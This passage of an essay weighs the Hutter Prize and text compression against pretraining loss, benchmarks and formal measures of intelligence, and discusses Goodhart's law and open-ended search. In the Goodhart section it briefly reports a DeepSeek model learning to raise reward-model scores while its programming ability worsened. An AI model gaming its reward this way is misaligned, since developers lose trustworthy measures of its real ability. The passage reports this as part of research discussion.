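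In the contest's list of questions and answers, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the Hutter Prize's organisers predict that major progress will come from programs that learn grammar from the data, rather than from people who write down thousands of rules. Mahoney expected the same in 2006, because writing knowledge into programs by hand had always needed too much work. Yet Orav and Knoll credit large improvements to giving the program new classes of word. In a talk, *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) suspects that recent entries are heavily overfitted to this one file, and asks whether they are learning syntax, meaning or just formatting.

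### Lifting the limits one at a time

Matt Mahoney keeps a ranking for the same gigabyte that still counts the decompressor but doesn't limit the hardware. In the March 2026 version of his *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, the leader is nncp, a transformer that learns from the file while compressing it. The table also includes a result for Chinchilla that doesn't count the model's parameters. Comparing the three results separates the effect of the prize's hardware limit from the effect of counting the decompressor.

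| | Hutter Prize | Mahoney's ranking | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 10 GB of memory, about 50 hours, no graphics processor | No limit | No limit |
| Does the program's size count? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Program | fx2-cmix | nncp | Chinchilla 70B |
| The Wikipedia gigabyte after compression | 110.8 MB | 107.3 MB | about 83 MB |

Lifting the hardware limit saves only about 3%. Not counting the model's size saves a further 23%, because the model can then use what it learned from other text. Some of that saving may come from memorization, since Chinchilla's training data could have included the same articles.

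*Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) provides some evidence that memory doesn't explain everything. Its compressor, built around a much smaller pretrained model, got 0.94 bits per byte on the 100-megabyte Wikipedia file that the prize used until 2020, compared with the last winner's 1.22. On a document published after the model's training data ended, it got 0.72. One document can't show how much of Wikipedia the model remembered, but it does show that the model predicts new text well. However, the prize's rules count the model's size, so to beat the last winner the model would have had to fit within the saving of about 3.5 megabytes, which is room for fewer than 2 million parameters at two bytes each.

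The essayist Gwern (2026), in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, does a similar calculation for large models. Suppose one model is a terabyte larger than another but saves an extra 0.01 bits, or 0.00125 bytes, on each byte of text. The larger model breaks even only after about 800 terabytes of text, 800,000 times the size of the prize's file. Gwern argues that this is why the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, apart from giving researchers convenient test files.

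The organisers reply that a network can learn as it compresses, so its parameters need not count. This is how nncp works. But such a network starts untrained and sees only one gigabyte, whereas most of a modern model's advantage comes from training on thousands of times as much. The organisers say they don't score entries on a secret test file because they could never be certain that it hadn't leaked, and because someone could train an enormous network on the entire internet, which might already contain the test text.

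The NanoGPT speedrun is the best evidence that the rules were to blame. It is also a public contest with a fixed prediction target, but its contestants use graphics processors and the same kind of network as the AI companies, and the number of parameters doesn't count against them. They set 77 records in under two years, while the prize made eight awards in 18 years, and developers of large commercial models have adopted the speedrun's optimiser, Muon. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because when the speedrun began, thousands of people already knew how to train language models and had good reasons to do it faster.

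People economise on whatever the rules penalise or limit. The Hutter Prize penalises size and limits processor time, so a compact rule written by an expert can beat a network that has to learn the rule from the text. In pretraining, people pay for computation and data, and have found ways to use more of both to lower loss. The prize's size penalty makes cheating almost impossible, but it also weakens the connection between the score and general ability. Pretraining can do without such a penalty partly because a company that lets test text leak into its training data mostly deceives itself about how good its model is. That protection disappears once the company publishes the score to impress customers.

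### Predicting text that doesn't exist yet

Gwern proposes to prevent cheating by testing systems on text that does not yet exist, so that nobody can store the answers in a program. Contestants would submit a frozen system trained on today's Wikipedia, and the organisers would score its predictions of the next month's or year's edits, with a fixed limit on computation. The task would also require some knowledge of the world, such as which facts are likely to go out of date.

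Every system would also receive the current champion's predictions as it goes along. A new entry could match the champion immediately by copying them, so its score would be only the bits it saves beyond that. A larger model that repeats the champion's predictions would score zero.

This is an improvement on penalising size, and the shared baseline would let a small team contribute without first repeating everyone else's training. But a contestant could edit Wikipedia in ways that her own system predicts, and the organisers would have to decide which edits to exclude. Much of the new text would report events that nobody could have foreseen, which would make small differences between systems harder to detect. The organisers would also still have to choose a limit on computation, and a bad choice could lead contestants back to hand-tuned programs.

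### Measuring intelligence directly

Other researchers have tried to define a score for intelligence itself, so that no proxy is necessary. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence is the most ambitious. For an agent π, it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled so that it never exceeds 1.

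The formula captures generality well, but it would be a poor guide for engineers even if someone could compute it. Suppose a machine learns to run a small shop, and the shortest program that simulates the shop and its customers is a million bits long. Mastering the shop adds at most 2^−1,000,000 to the machine's score. The score rises noticeably only when the machine improves in very simple environments or in an immense number of complicated ones.

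In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness built a practical test from the measure. It generates random programs in a tiny programming language, lets an agent interact with each one, and averages the rewards. The test needs little enough computation that it can be used to compare simple learning agents. But short random programs have little in common with shops, and an agent could get much better at the test without getting better at running a shop. Text has a different bias, towards whatever people chose to write about, which is mostly an advantage for someone who wants a machine to be useful to people.

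Chollet proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill at a fixed task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like with built-in knowledge or more training data. A fair comparison must therefore account for what each system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks are from the old ones.

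By this standard, the loss of a finished language model measures skill acquired from a great deal of training data. A score that adds up the loss from the start of learning is closer to what Chollet wants. Suppose learner A loses 4 bits on each of the first 100 symbols and 1 bit on each one after that. Learner B loses 4 bits on each of the first 500 symbols and 0.8 bits on each one after that. B does better in a test after training. But over the first 1,000 symbols, A loses 1,300 bits in total and B loses 2,400, and B doesn't catch up until 6,500 symbols.

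The Hutter Prize uses a total of this kind and accounts for built-in knowledge by including the size of the program. This makes it much closer to Chollet's definition than pretraining is, and its organisers say that compressing data in sequence covers continual learning and learning from a few examples. Yet pretraining produced the more general systems. After acquiring enormous amounts of skill through training, models could learn some new tasks, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3, from very little experience. Chollet could correctly reply that they do so with knowledge they acquired very inefficiently. That matters a lot to someone who wants to understand learning, but less to someone who only wants a machine that can do new things.

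Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the word "intelligence" and measure generality, defined as average performance over a broad range of tasks:

E_G(M) = E[f_M(t)],

where f_M(t) is the model's score on task t and the average is over tasks drawn from some distribution Q. They show that models which do better on ARC, Chollet's set of visual puzzles, are often not the ones that people prefer to use or that do best on practical tasks. They also argue that nobody needs to assume a single hidden quality called intelligence, or a permanent list of tasks that reveal it. An engineer can build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo without believing in "athletic intelligence".

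They concede that an average can hide a lot, since one model may fail only on easy tasks and another only on hard ones. They therefore add a measure of how success is spread over levels of difficulty. If ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by success, then

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, and Γ = 1/S,

with a higher Γ meaning more generality. Used alone, this has an awkward consequence. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder has a Γ of 1.22, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a Γ of 0.11. The second model can do everything the first can and much more, but the formula calls it less general. Anyone who used Γ as a target would have to combine it with a measure of how much the model can do.

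The average is a sensible target, but it depends on Q, so somebody has to decide which tasks count and how much. Choosing a mixture of data for a compression test poses the same difficulty. A large collection of text at least provides a ready-made mixture, though nobody chose it to represent the abilities that matter.

### Exams that run out

Dhar and colleagues also point out that fixed benchmarks lose their value once models approach the top score. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, was saturated in about 14 months. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the only one still unsolved by any AI, and Epoch declared the tier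 saturated. Scores on ARC have also risen. ARC Prize has verified a score of 98% on the original version, and the best score on its replacement, ARC-AGI-3, rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% six months later, which Astra achieved with the standard harness.

Such exams are informative. Roitblat wrote in 2025 that models could report insights people had already published but couldn't find new ones, and Astra's result on problems with unpublished solutions is evidence against that. But if a model solves none of an exam's problems, its developers can't tell which changes have brought it closer to solving one, and once it has solved them all, experts have to write a harder exam. Their time is expensive, and they make mistakes. Epoch's corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

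Log loss has no top score to reach, because nobody knows the entropy of text and new text appears every day. It also shows improvement long before a model can pass any exam. It stays useful as models get better, though lowering it takes more and more compute. Models soon reach the top score on an exam, but until then it may be a much more sensitive test of a particular skill. Developers therefore have good reason to use the loss to guide pretraining and exams to check that the right abilities are improving.

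### When the measure becomes the target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something, which is now known as Goodhart's law. A school's exam results may be a good sign of how well it teaches until the government pays schools by results and teachers start drilling pupils on past papers. Chollet notes a similar effect in machine-learning competitions, where the winning programs are often so specialised that nobody can use them on the real problem.

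During training, DeepSeek's model learned to get higher scores from a reward model while its programming results got worse. Log loss has been a much more reliable proxy. Developers have reduced it for years, and studies comparing loss with ability still found that models with lower loss usually did better on tests.

This is probably because new text, unlike a reward model, contains no scoring mistakes for a model to exploit. A model can still lower its loss in useless ways, such as by learning how web pages arrange their menus. But each of these improvements saves a limited number of bits, and then the model has to learn something else. For text, useless improvements therefore mostly delay the useful ones. For photographs, the delay could be very long because so much of the data is camera noise.

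Another problem with prediction is that the loss rewards a model for predicting what an author wrote even when it is false, and more computation can't fix this. A perfect predictor would continue a bad medical website with more bad advice. Lowering the loss improves a model's predictions of what people write, which requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. It doesn't train the model to favor true statements over false ones, so developers have to do that afterwards.

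### Objectives that lead the wrong way

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman object to ambitious objectives even when nobody games them. In an experiment published in 2011, they evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze with a dead end close to the exit. When they selected the robots that finished nearest to the exit, they got stuck in the dead end, and 3 of 40 runs succeeded. When they ignored the exit and selected robots that ended up somewhere new, 39 of 40 runs succeeded.

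Their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) argues more generally that the steps leading to a great achievement often don't resemble it, so people who accept only visible progress towards the goal will reject those steps. The first computers used vacuum tubes, for example, but the inventors of the vacuum tube weren't trying to build a computer.

The Hutter Prize fits this description well. Its organisers warn that a contestant with a great new idea has no chance of winning without combining it with existing ones, and the result is a single family of programs. *cmix-obias*, a more recent submission, modifies a modified version of the 2024 winner, and its additions include a 23,002-byte trained network. Mahoney's ranking shows what such a contest can miss. A program that relies on a small LSTM and uses 9 MB of memory is in 45th place, compressing the test file to 174 MB. Another LSTM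 program, which uses 42 GB of memory, is fourth and compresses it to 113 MB. The small program's result would have given little reason to expect much from the large one, and the prize's memory limit would have excluded the large one.

Pretraining loss has been less misleading, but not harmless. If researchers had judged every idea by its score on the Penn Treebank, a small dataset, they might have dropped the transformer, which had only a slight lead there. They kept working on it partly because it did well at translation and trained quickly on parallel hardware, so it helped that people were pursuing several objectives at once.

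Abandoning the objective would be a mistake. In the maze, a robot could do something new only by ending up in a different place, and there were few enough places that the robots eventually reached the exit. But there are endless ways to write a new training program, and nearly all are useless. When Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, neither of its AI systems beat the starting program. As a compromise for the new prize, Gwern suggests a small bonus for correctly predicting rare bits that every rival got wrong. This would give contestants a reason to try unusual methods before those methods could win overall, while still rewarding only correct predictions.
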